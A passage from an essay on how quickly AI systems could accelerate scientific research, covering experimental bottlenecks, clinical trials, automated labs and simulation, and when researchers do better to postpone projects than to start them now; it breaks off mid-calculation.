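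Eliezer Yudkowsky, coauthor of the book on superintelligence discussed earlier, thinks a superintelligence would need far less data than people do. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", humanity receives a coded message from space. Mathematicians notice that it almost repeats after 16,384 bits, because each stretch of that length is one row of a picture. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a large enough team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling objects from one or two frames. Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but on this view still far less efficiently than is possible.

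In the story's boldest claim, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. The blogger titotal quotes this passage and criticises it.

Thinking of a hypothesis is much easier than finding out whether it's true. Galileo's law says that the distance an object has fallen grows with the square of the time, so a graph of its position against time is a parabola. Three frames of webcam video of a falling apple could suggest this law, but they couldn't test it, because a parabola can fit any three positions at three different times. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's would be far harder, because their predictions for an apple near the ground differ by only about one part in a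 billion, which a webcam can't detect however intelligent its user is.

Yudkowsky's more general point still matters, because people often use experiments badly. Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If each test can instead rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 tests are enough, because 2^20 is just over a million. A researcher who can plan all 20 in advance can run them at the same time, so they take no longer than one test. But greater intelligence cannot reduce the number below 20, because each test has only two possible results.

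In biology, few experiments can rule out half of the possible explanations, and their results are often unclear. Part of a better researcher's skill would be designing experiments that rule out more of them and give clearer results. Existing data can also answer new questions, as when AlphaFold learned from 170,000 known protein structures. Neither method helps if all the existing data fit two theories equally well.

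### Two models of the bottleneck from 2026

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search among hypotheses. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction r of all the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance of picking a useful one is

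β + (1 − β) × r

If r is 0.1, a researcher with a β of 0.1 picks a useful hypothesis 19% of the time, and one with a β of 0.9 does so 91% of the time. The second researcher therefore makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can't exceed a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1).

Luuk simulated searches in which each test took either 1 unit of time, as it might in software, or 100 units, as it might in a laboratory. Even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed about nine tests, one after another, so finishing took 9.4 units when tests were fast and 902 when they were slow.

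That result follows mostly from the model's assumptions. Each test takes a fixed time, and the researcher can't run tests side by side, replace them with simulations or learn anything by reasoning alone. The ceiling of 9 depends on assuming that an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1, and would be 100 if the true value were 0.009. The model shows that perfect judgement doesn't remove the need for tests, but we can't use it to work out how many tests biology needs.

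Luuk also argues that reasoning alone rarely settles questions about the physical world. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. More intelligence in 1964 might have led to a better detector sooner, but someone would still have had to build it. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception.

People can also be the bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a task into many small decisions. People have to make the decisions that are new to the AI system, check the work and correct mistakes. If the share of new decisions stays the same, a task that is twice as large takes twice as much human effort. In one simulation with 30% new decisions, a more capable AI system cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but human effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. By Amdahl's law, the time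 people need for new decisions limits the speed-up, just as incompressible time does.

Liang considers Amodei's 5 to 10 years consistent with this model and treats waiting for experiments as a separate, additional delay. But the model assumes that only people can make the new decisions, so it applies well to today's AI tools and much less to general AI researchers, who by definition would make most of those decisions themselves. Liang acknowledges that an AI system that kept learning during a task would also need less and less help. Luuk's bottleneck would remain in both cases, because it doesn't depend on who does the thinking.

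### Clinical trials

Drug trials are the most obvious case of waiting, but Amodei argues that much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. When a drug's effect is small, researchers need many patients to distinguish that effect from chance.

For a trial with two equal groups and the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

16 / d²

where d is the size of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25. So if AI systems designed drugs that were four times as effective, trials could be 16 times smaller and doctors could find enough patients much sooner.

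Safety testing limits this gain. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. A stronger drug doesn't reduce that number, although doctors could accept more uncertainty about a cure for a deadly disease. A smaller trial also doesn't shorten the time each patient has to spend in it. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years, a large effect may show up after two or three years, but not after a week.

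Amodei uses COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that trials can be fast. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines after about nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. Some of the delay was administrative. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on one vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. But COVID-19 was unusually well suited to fast trials, because the virus was spreading so quickly that they soon had enough infections to compare the groups. That wouldn't happen with a rare or slow disease.

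How much faster drug development becomes therefore depends heavily on the trials. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to find a candidate drug for a lung disease in 18 months, which usually takes at least five to six years. Suppose finding a candidate normally takes five and a half years, and trials and approval take seven more. The total would fall from 12.5 years to 8.5, making development only about 1.5 times as fast. If trials took one year, which Amodei considers possible for drugs that work very well, the total would be 2.5 years, and development would be five times as fast.

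Drugs against ageing would be the hardest to test, because their full effects take decades to appear. Researchers could instead measure something in the blood that predicts how long people will live. But they would need long studies of at least a few drugs that improve this measurement to know whether such drugs also lengthen life. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models will reduce this problem, but those models would also need checking against what happens in people.

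### Automated laboratories

Robots can already run some experiments much faster than people. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a robot chemist that did 688 experiments in 8 days. A person taking half a day for each would have needed 344 days, about 40 times as long. The robot gained most of its speed by working day and night and handling 16 samples at once. Each reaction took as long as ever, so someone who needed one result before planning the next experiment would have gained much less.

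In automated laboratories, choosing experiments better may matter more than the robots. One projection for materials science is a speed-up of 10 to 100 times. Robotics is projected to contribute a factor of 2, continuous work a factor of 2 to 3, and software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment a factor of 5 to 20. If this is right, better choices can replace many experiments in that field, which supports a value of ρ closer to zero. New methods can also shorten steps that look fixed. Another automated system fused a powder by heating it for ten minutes instead of two to six hours.

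Many of the delays come from ordinary problems such as shipping and planning. A protein-engineering project with an automated laboratory took six months, including shipping time, compared with 6 to 12 months by the usual methods. The team thinks better planning could have cut this to two months, and that continuous operation in a laboratory with everything in one place could have cut it to one or two weeks, without speeding up the biology itself.

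Reliability is a harder problem. If an experiment has 100 steps and a robot does each one correctly 99% of the time, the whole experiment will succeed in only 37% of attempts. To succeed in 90% of attempts, the robot would have to do each step correctly 99.9% of the time. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber seal was ruining an experiment. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. General AI researchers with good cameras might do this well, but today's automated laboratories work best with procedures that people have already made reliable.

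They are also expensive to set up, so they suit experiments that researchers repeat thousands of times. A biologist who changes direction every month may be better off working by hand. No laboratory can make human cells divide much faster without changing the cells, which might make the results useless for medicine.

### Simulation

Simulation could have a larger effect than robots because it replaces experiments. Suppose good simulations removed nine-tenths of both the laboratory work and the waiting in the 60-month project at the start of this section. If the remaining work were sped up as before, the project would take about one month instead of 7.4, a speed-up of about 60 times instead of 8.

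MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in materials science, robotics and studies of how drugs move through the body. In these fields, researchers know many of the basic equations or can collect plenty of data. Cells are much harder to simulate. McCarty gives the example of mice without Akt1, a gene with several important roles in cells. About 40% died soon after birth, while the rest survived and seemed normal. A useful simulation would have to predict both outcomes, and biologists would need many more experiments to build it.

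AI systems would need slow experiments to build the simulations that would later make experiments unnecessary. Once a simulation works, any number of researchers can use it at almost no cost, so biology might speed up only a little at first and much more later. Researchers would still have to test the most important predictions on real cells and patients. A simulation that is correct for 95% of drugs could be very useful for choosing candidates but far too unreliable to replace a trial.

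### Which fields would speed up most

The table compares several fields by how long a typical test takes and how researchers might avoid the wait. The times are rough.

| Field | Time for one test | Best way to reduce the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing time only | None needed |
| AI research | Hours to months | Use smaller models, build more chips |
| Cell biology | Days to weeks | Run tests side by side, simulate cells |
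| Animal research | Months or more | Use cells or lab-grown tissue instead |
| Medicine | Years, sometimes decades | Develop stronger drugs, measure early signs of benefit |
| Particle physics | Years to decades, including construction | Analyse old data again, build better detectors |

Mathematics could speed up almost as much as thinking does, apart from the time people need to understand the results. AI research comes next, but only if researchers can learn about large models from small experiments or the supply of chips grows quickly. In cell biology, a tenfold speed-up seems possible with enough automated laboratories. Medicine would probably gain less in the first decade, because even excellent drugs would still need trials. Particle physics might gain least, since a new accelerator takes many years to build.

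MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress depends on the average across fields. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the other half twice as fast, the average would be 11 times as fast. But many technologies need progress in several fields, one after another. If a new treatment normally took five years of computing followed by five years of trials, making the computing 20 times as fast and the trials twice as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 2.75, a speed-up of only 3.6 times.

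The average can also change over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that a sector may shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises quickly. If software became almost free while medical care stayed expensive, people would spend a larger share of their money on medical care, and slow progress in medicine would count for more in the average.

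## When it is better to wait than to start a project now

If AI systems will soon do some kinds of research many times faster than people do today, a project started now might finish only shortly before AI systems would have produced the same result, or even after. Whether the project is still worth starting depends on what people gain by having the result early.

### What an earlier result is worth

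In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats a colleague's harsh joke that a Fields Medal shows the winner had the talent for important work but used it on something else. Bostrom doesn't deny that the theorems matter, but he credits the medallist only for how much sooner they were proved, because someone else would usually have proved them later.

Suppose a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis in January 2025 after twenty years of work. If Alpöge and Claude would still have released their proof in November 2026, the mathematician's work would have brought the result forward by less than two years.

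Bostrom accepts that getting a result even slightly sooner can be very valuable if people use it at once. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier in an epidemic saves lives. If a theorem just leads to more theorems, proving it a few months earlier matters only if that later work is important and urgent. He therefore suggests that some of the best minds leave the eternal questions of mathematics and philosophy to more capable successors, and work on making sure that such successors exist. He adds in a footnote that he isn't telling everyone to give up pure mathematics.

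In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Häggström (2014) calls this view wise and balanced, though he expected it to anger many of his colleagues. The best objection he could think of is that the value of mathematics lies in human beings doing it. He feels this way about chess, since he enjoys studying grandmasters' games but not those of stronger computer programs. But hardly anyone except mathematicians can enjoy a difficult proof, so the argument comes close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' pleasure.

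A commenter replied that mathematicians aim for understanding and that theorems are only a by-product. Häggström agreed, but asked why the understanding must come from unenhanced people. The commenter's point looks stronger now than it did in 2014, because AI systems have produced proofs that nobody can yet explain. If understanding is the aim, a human proof only needs to come before people understand the AI's proof, which could be years after its release.

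Häggström also noticed a puzzle. On the same day, two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a formula about the cheapest way to match workers with jobs when the costs are random. Suppose that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without them nobody would have found a proof for another ten years. Then neither group alone brought the result forward, because the other would have announced it that day anyway. Each proof therefore has no value by Bostrom's measure, even though the two together brought the result forward by ten years.

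The puzzle is less troubling for someone deciding whether to start. If each group had a 50% chance of success, one group alone would give an expected advance of five years. A second group raises the chance of at least one proof to 75% and the expected advance to 7.5 years. When the second group begins, its work therefore adds 2.5 expected years, even if it later turns out to be redundant.

Predicting when people will need a result is often hard. Another commenter cited the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old and helped Google rank web pages. If mathematicians had proved it fifty years later, Google would have lost nothing, but a delay of 200 years would have mattered. Häggström answered that researchers have to choose problems under uncertainty anyway, and can't avoid judging which are urgent.

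### A test for postponing a project

*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple test. Researchers should put a project off if

date of the new research technology + time the project takes with it ≤ date when people will use the result

The post's invented example is Project Uranus, a five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Suppose an AI system arrives in 2035 that can do the study in one year, and no spacecraft can reach those resources before 2080. The AI system could finish the study in 2036, 44 years before anyone needed it. Researchers who did the study now would gain nothing and lose five years they could have spent on something else.

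A project that fails the test may still not be worth starting. If people could start using the result in 2031, they would lose five years of benefits by waiting until 2036, but those benefits might be small compared with what the researchers could achieve by doing something else. The dates are also not known exactly, according to the post, and a result may be more useful at some times than at others. A commenter points out that better technology makes someone else more likely to do the project in time. Researchers who overlook this will overestimate how much difference their own work makes.

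### How long to wait when tools improve steadily

The test assumes a single new technology, but computers improve a little all the time. In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out what this means for large calculations. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assume that the computing power a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months, and that a team buys one computer and keeps it to the end. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer and the team waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

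s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

The first term is the wait, and the second is the calculation on the faster machine.

Each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about 3.9% (ln 2 / 18). For a calculation of ten months, that saves only 0.4 months, so waiting loses time. At 26 months the saving is exactly one month. The team should therefore start at once if the calculation takes less than 26 months, and otherwise wait until it would take 26. This gives

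best wait = 26 × ln(N / 26)

For a 60-month calculation, the best wait is about 22 months. The calculation then takes 26 months, so it finishes 48 months from now instead of 60. The team could wait 52 months and still finish in 60, because the calculation would then take eight months. Gottbrath and colleagues suggest spending the wait at the beach, but the team could also do a shorter project first.

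The same formula works for research if its speed grows steadily. The table compares the original assumption with one in which research speed doubles every year, which changes the 26 months to 17. All figures are in months.

| Length if started now | Best wait, doubling every 18 months | Finish | Best wait, doubling every year | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 23 |
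| 36 | 8 | 34 | 13 | 30 |
| 60 | 22 | 48 | 22 | 39 |
| 120 | 40 | 66 | 34 | 51 |

If the speed of research projects doubles every year, waiting to start saves very little time on a two-year project and a lot on a ten-year one. But that rate is only an assumption. AI systems have improved faster than that on some tasks, but the speed of a whole project also depends on experiments.

Waiting is less useful when part of a project is incompressible, meaning that faster research can't shorten it. If 24 of the 60 months are incompressible and research speed doubles yearly, only the other 36 months shrink. The best wait falls to 13 months, and the project finishes 54 months from now, only six months sooner than if it started now. If the incompressible part comes first, as in a study that follows patients before anyone analyses the data, the team should start that part now. After those 24 months,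 the remaining work would take nine months instead of 36, and the team would finish 33 months from now.

Space travellers face a similar problem, because a faster ship that leaves later may overtake them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the wait calculation. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he found that for a journey of six light years and growth of 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years and would arrive 145 years later. Unlike travellers on a slow ship, researchers can often switch to a faster method partway through.

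### Why starting now can still be better

Suppose the team with the 60-month project can adopt every new tool as soon as it appears. If research speed doubles yearly, the amount of work done after t months, measured in months at today's speed, is

17.3 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

This reaches 60 after about 26 months. So a team that starts now and keeps updating its tools finishes 13 months earlier than one that waits for the best moment to start and then never updates them. Waiting can't make the result arrive sooner in this case.

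The early work may still achieve little. If the same team started a year later, it would finish 29.4 months from now instead of 25.9. The first year of work brings the result forward by only three and a half months, so the team should wait if it has something better to do with that year.

AI companies face the same choice when they train large models. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run should last if developers want the most from their money by a fixed date. If better chips are the only reason to wait, a run should last 3.6 years. If algorithms also improve and budgets grow, and developers have to keep the chips and algorithm they started with, that falls to 6.5 months. If they can add new chips during the run but can't change the algorithm, it is 10.2 months. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this analysis, later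 assumed faster progress in algorithms and estimated a limit of 8.6 months, without counting budget growth. Most researchers are more flexible, since they can change their methods halfway through a project.

In 1998, eight years after it began, the Human Genome Project still expected to need another five years to read the first human genome. The biologist Craig Venter founded a company that year to do it in two with newer methods. According to a commenter on *The longest training run*, the public project then changed its methods too, and both finished a first draft at about the same time. Venter's company also used data that the public project had released, so the project's early start helped the competitor that caught up with it.

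Something similar happened with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. People have had a proof since the 1990s, but translating it into Lean is a huge task. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes a five-year project to do this, which began in about October 2024 and is funded by a British research agency. In August 2026 Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

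Claude started from existing work, which a simple wait calculation leaves out when it suggests that Buzzard should have waited. In a technical note, Anthropic says the proof built on Mathlib, Buzzard's own project and another human project about the theorem. Without these, Claude would have had more to do, though nobody can say whether it would have needed a few more days or another generation of models. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. If he's right, having a checked proof three years early has little value in itself, and the useful part of his project is what other mathematicians can learn from it or build on.

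Early work can also show whether a larger project is worth doing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can adopt AI fully now, wait for better systems, or run a small trial first. The same comparison applies to a research group. Suppose a study will cost 100 with next year's tools, and its result will be worth either 80 or 160, depending on how good those tools turn out to be. Both cases are equally likely. A group that waits will do the study only in the better case, so its expected gain is

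0.5 × (160 − 100) = 30

Now suppose that a pilot study costs 10 and teaches the group to ask better questions, which makes the result worth a quarter more, either 100 or 200. The expected gain becomes

0.5 × (200 − 100) − 10 = 40

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than 20. But if the group learns nothing from a pilot, the pilot is just an extra cost, and a group can't use Tewari's model to predict how much it will learn.

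Waiting also becomes a problem if everyone does it. The Arizona astronomers could go to the beach because other people kept buying computers, which paid for the development of better ones. Some doctoral students worry that an AI system will do this year's work better next year. Isola (2026) replies in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* that next year's AI may not exist without their work. This is a good reply for people who study AI, but it is weaker in fields that contribute little to AI progress, such as history.

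### When nobody knows the date

The transition might come soon, late or never, so researchers have to compare several possible futures. Suppose a project would produce a result in 5 years. Without the project, the result would arrive in 20 years, or one year after the transition if that is sooner. Researchers who ignore the transition will expect the project to bring the result forward by 15 years.

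Now give the transition a 30% chance of coming in 3 years, a 40% chance of coming in 10, and a 30% chance of coming in 25. In the first case, AI systems produce the result in year 4, before the project finishes, so the advance is zero. In the second, they would produce it in year 11, and the advance is 6 years. In the third, the transition comes too late to matter, and the advance is still 15 years. Altogether

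expected advance = 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.9 years

So if each year of advance is worth the same, the possibility of a transition removes more than half of the project's value. But the project still has considerable value, even though the transition will probably come within ten years.

Using the average transition date, 12.4 years from now, would give an advance of 8.4 years. That is too high, because a very late transition raises the average date but can't increase the advance beyond 15 years.

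About two-thirds of the expected advance comes from the future in which the transition takes 25 years. A researcher who gives this future only a 30% chance should still give it a lot of weight, because present work makes the most difference there. The same reasoning answers a worry that Isola discusses. A student who develops algorithms for diagnosing cancer may hear that AI will cure the disease in N years. Isola replies that many people will need a diagnosis during those years, and that the cure might take ten times as long.

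The length of the project matters too. The table uses the same probabilities and gives the advance in years.

| Project takes | Transition in 3 years | In 10 years | In 25 years | Expected advance | If researchers ignore the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 9 | 18 | 9.6 | 18 |
| 5 years | 0 | 6 | 15 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 10 years | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.4 | 10 |

The two-year project keeps 53% of its value, while the ten-year project keeps only 34%. Researchers who expect a transition should therefore prefer shorter projects, or longer ones that produce useful results along the way.

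The team with the five-year project could wait three years to see whether the early transition happens, and start only if it doesn't. The team would then finish in year 8, for an advance of 3 years if the transition came in year 10 and 12 years if it came in year 25. Waiting would therefore reduce the expected advance from 6.9 years to 4.8. But there is a 30% chance that waiting would save the team three years of wasted work, or 0.9 years on average. Starting now is better unless the team could use those 0.9 years to achieve more than 2.1 years of advance elsewhere.

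Different probabilities would change the answer. If the chance of a transition in 3 years were 80%, and the other two dates each had a 10% chance, the expected advance would be only 2.1 years. People who disagree about whether to wait therefore mostly disagree about when AI systems will be good enough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Kennedy argued that it would be wrong for space travellers to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough that beats the known rate of growth, because a discovery in one field was unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. General AI researchers could be an exception, because they would affect nearly every field at once, but his warning is still a good reason not to plan for only the earliest date.

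### How scientists apply this

Some scientists already choose projects this way. In a talk at MIT, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) told young researchers to ask whether a project will still matter when it is finished. Sohl-Dickstein works at Anthropic and is best known for inventing diffusion models, a method behind many image generators. He thinks AI systems may be able to do researchers' intellectual work within about two to five years. He most wants students to avoid working hard for two years on something they could have done in three days if they had started two years later.

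Doing two years of work in three days, as in that example, is a speed-up of about 240 times, so research speed would have to double every three months. Even then, waiting two years would be too long. By the astronomers' formula, a student with a two-year project should wait about seven months and would finish twelve months from now. A student who could keep adopting new tools during the project would do better to start at once.

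Sohl-Dickstein recommends focused projects in fairly large teams, because they finish sooner. He thinks the same reasoning discourages open-ended exploration, a conclusion he calls horrifying but probably true. The table above supports his preference for short projects. His pessimism about exploration is less convincing, because someone who is exploring can change questions and tools more easily than a large team with a fixed plan. He also advises researchers to choose stranger projects than they are inclined to, which seems to favour at least some exploration.

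He suggests checking whether better AI would make the work more useful or replace it. For years, researchers designed by hand the features that programs used to recognise images. Then larger models trained on more data learned better features, which made the hand-designed ones irrelevant. By contrast, a method that works better with more computing power gains from the same progress.

Sohl-Dickstein's last test, which he thinks scientists neglect most, is how many other people are doing the same thing. If everyone who hears about a project immediately thinks it is a good idea, perhaps ten other groups are already working on it. Publishing first would then make the result available only slightly sooner. This version of Bostrom's argument applies even without AI.

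This reasoning is harder to apply when the competitor is a company that keeps its progress secret. Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues were writing a Lean version of a proof about the densest way to pack balls in eight dimensions. In autumn 2025, a company called Math, Inc. told them that its AI system, Gauss, had done smaller parts of the project. Then the messages stopped, and Hariharan told Scientific American that his team didn't know how far the company had got or whether it was still working on the problem.

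The team had estimated that the eight-dimensional proof would take six more months with existing tools. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss then translated the proof for 24 dimensions in two weeks. With a reliable forecast from the company, the team might have worked on something else in the meantime. 人民网's *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes scientists' fears that AI agents will get to their results first.

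A doctorate is different again, because the student gains skills as well as results. Isola tells students that a five-year doctorate is still worth starting, since they can change direction whenever the frontier of knowledge moves. He expects becoming an expert to take about as many hours as before, and thinks human experts will remain necessary even if AI systems become smarter. If he is right, waiting only delays the training. If general AI researchers make human experts unnecessary within five years, the student will have trained for a profession that no longer exists, but spending those years waiting for better tools would also have left the student without a profession.

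## Which present research keeps its value

Some present projects would lose nearly all their value in a transition, while others would lose very little. The economist Joshua Gans has made an argument that, if correct, puts the value of most present projects at risk.

### Answers on demand

Most academic research is done before anyone needs the answer. Someone thinks of a question that might matter one day, spends a year or more on it and publishes the answer, so that anyone who later has the problem can look it up. Gans calls this "presearch" in *What will AI do to (p)research?* and notes that most of the resulting knowledge is never used. People do it anyway because research takes so much longer than looking something up. If an AI system could produce the answer within minutes, people could wait until they had the problem and then ask. Searching the literature might even take longer than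 having the system do the research again.

Gans tested how far this has already gone. He started with a half-serious idea that time travellers couldn't get rich by trading on future share prices, because other time travellers would trade first. An OpenAI model wrote a proof in five minutes, he had a draft in about an hour, and *Economics Letters* accepted the paper after one round of review. He chose an easy topic, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder ones.

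A simple calculation shows when it pays to do research in advance. Suppose a study costs c whenever someone does it, p is the chance that anyone will need the answer, and d is the damage from having to wait for the study at that point. Doing it in advance is worthwhile if

c < p × (c + d)

Suppose a study costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of being useful, and that waiting two years for the answer when it was needed would do $10 million of damage. The expected cost of putting off the study is 2% of the combined $10.1 million, or $202,000, so the study is worth doing now. If an AI system could later do it in a day for $100, the wait would do only about $13,700 of damage, and the expected cost of putting it off would fall to $276. Someone who expected such a system shouldn't spend $100,000 on the study today. But $276 is still more than $100, so once the system existed, it would be worth having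 it do the study in advance.

So Gans makes a strong case against paying people to do slow research that only later users will need. The case is weaker as a prediction that research ahead of use will end, because AI would make such research cheaper too. Gans also limits the argument to knowledge that AI can physically produce on demand, so it doesn't cover questions that take a five-year experiment to answer.

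In a later post, Gans reports that after a year of trying, he couldn't produce good papers much faster. He had to judge for himself which ideas were worth pursuing, and he thinks AI lacks the taste to do this. But he still expects papers to become less valuable as people get used to asking AI for answers.

### Questions nobody has asked

Research can be done on demand only if someone knows what to ask for. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations implied waves that nobody had detected and that later became the basis for radio. According to the article, an AI system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted new ones perfectly without ever finding radio.

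A general AI researcher might do better. If someone in 1860 had asked it for a faster way to send messages across the Atlantic, it could have worked out the physics and invented radio. It's harder when nobody knows there is a problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. People who owned refrigerators wanted a solution only after research had shown them the danger.

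Unknown questions are a good reason to keep doing research in advance, but AI systems could do it if someone told them to look for unknown dangers. Unknown questions are a reason for human research today only if the discovery would be useful before AI systems would make it, as an early warning about ozone would be.

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models how people might divide the work with AI. In the model, questions are harder to answer the further they lie from what people already know. When AI "geniuses" arrive, human geniuses at first specialise in the furthest questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. This fits the evidence that AI systems are weaker at choosing questions than at answering them, but people's advantage may not last.

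### Results that people can use soon

Gans's argument need not apply to research whose results people will use before the transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until then. The benefit in that period can still be large. If a better treatment for infections in newborns saved 5,000 lives a year from 2028, and AI systems would otherwise have found it in 2036, the research would save 40,000 lives.

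The prospect of a transition can even make saving a life now more valuable. If a drug gives heart patients three more years, and there is a 30% chance that AI systems will find a cure in time to give them another 20, the drug adds nine years on average (3 + 0.3 × 20) to each patient's life.

Many results take a long time to reach anyone, which weakens this defence. If hospitals need ten years to adopt the treatment for newborns, a discovery in 2028 saves nobody before 2038. Researchers who justify their work this way should therefore prefer problems where someone is ready to use the answer, such as how to get more patients to take a drug that already works.

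### Slow studies and lasting records

Long studies that can't be sped up much can keep their value even if nobody uses them before the transition. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post by the AI safety writer Vladimir Nesov, gives the example of ageing research, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. The more data people collect now, the sooner AI systems could take over the research.

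Suppose researchers start a study in 2026 that follows 50-year-olds for 20 years to learn which changes in their blood come before dementia. They'll finish in 2046. If AI systems start the same study in 2036, they won't finish until 2056, however intelligent they are, so starting now brings the result forward by ten years.

But AI systems might not need the same study. If they could answer the question by 2038 from existing data and better models of the brain, the 20-year study would finish too late to matter. Researchers might also measure the wrong things, though they can reduce that risk by storing samples. UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited about half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and froze their blood. Researchers have since used newer methods to measure thousands of proteins in some of it.

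Data can also be valuable because AI systems learn from it, as AlphaFold did from the public database of protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data now for the problems where we most want AI's help. If progress becomes very fast, getting that help even a few months sooner could matter a lot.

However, later researchers can often collect the same data much more cheaply. Sequencing the first human genome cost billions of dollars, and a laboratory can now sequence one for less than a thousand. If robots will soon make a set of measurements at a tenth of the price, it is better to wait unless someone needs the data sooner or the thing being measured is disappearing. Nobody can record a language after its last speaker has died, or take a sample from a glacier that has melted.

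Telescopes and particle accelerators take years to build, so starting now can save later researchers a long wait. But AI systems might design a much better instrument, and a half-built accelerator is hard to change.

### Theory for AI systems to finish

Theoretical work seems the most likely to lose its value, because it is mostly thinking. Nesov argues, however, that even a hopelessly incomplete theory can be worth developing shortly before AI takes over research. His example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal decision-makers reason, which some people hope will help make AI safe. People may be decades from any practical use for it, but if they have worked out what the problems are, they can tell AI systems to continue in that direction. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what to study.

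This argument doesn't require the transition to come late. The AI proofs about Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis give it some support, because they built on decades-old human work. However, that work was finished mathematics, and Nesov is mainly defending unfinished theories.

One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepts that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing but thinks short timelines cut the value of such work by a factor of about ten. It takes time away from testing existing AI systems and from policy. The theory might also be wrong and could lead AI systems in a bad direction. He adds that researchers who enjoy long-term theory have a motive to believe an argument that lets them continue.

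The factor of ten is a guess, and even if it's right, the best choice depends on what else the person could work on. If someone's theory would have been worth 20 times as much as their next best project, it would still be worth twice as much after a tenfold reduction. For most people the difference between their two best options is probably much smaller, so Charbel-Raphaël's objection would usually hold.

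Other commenters doubted that AI companies would use computing power on a theory their leaders don't respect. One replied that outside researchers could use the public models, since no company had stayed far ahead for long. Others thought the companies might keep their best systems for themselves. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an unreleased system, which supports that worry. Theorists who take Nesov's advice should therefore explain clearly why their work matters and how to check progress, and postpone work that needs a lot of programming until programming takes little effort.

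### Decisions that can't be left to later AI

Some research informs decisions that people have to make before very capable AI can advise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we can probably leave nanotechnology to a future superintelligence that does what people want, though a few people should still become experts on it. We can't leave a problem that arises before such AI exists. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to seize control of a country, and later AI systems would then obey that group.

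An opportunity to prevent a problem can also disappear long before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that could influence how many they build later. New agreements on the use of outer space may come by about 2027, and the last major one has lasted nearly 60 years. New institutions can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject before they can make good decisions about it.

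In other cases, people can agree only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of controlling all the resources that superintelligence makes available, and that the value of a share is its square root, so that the first resources matter most. Without an agreement, each country expects a value of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the other 20%, each expects

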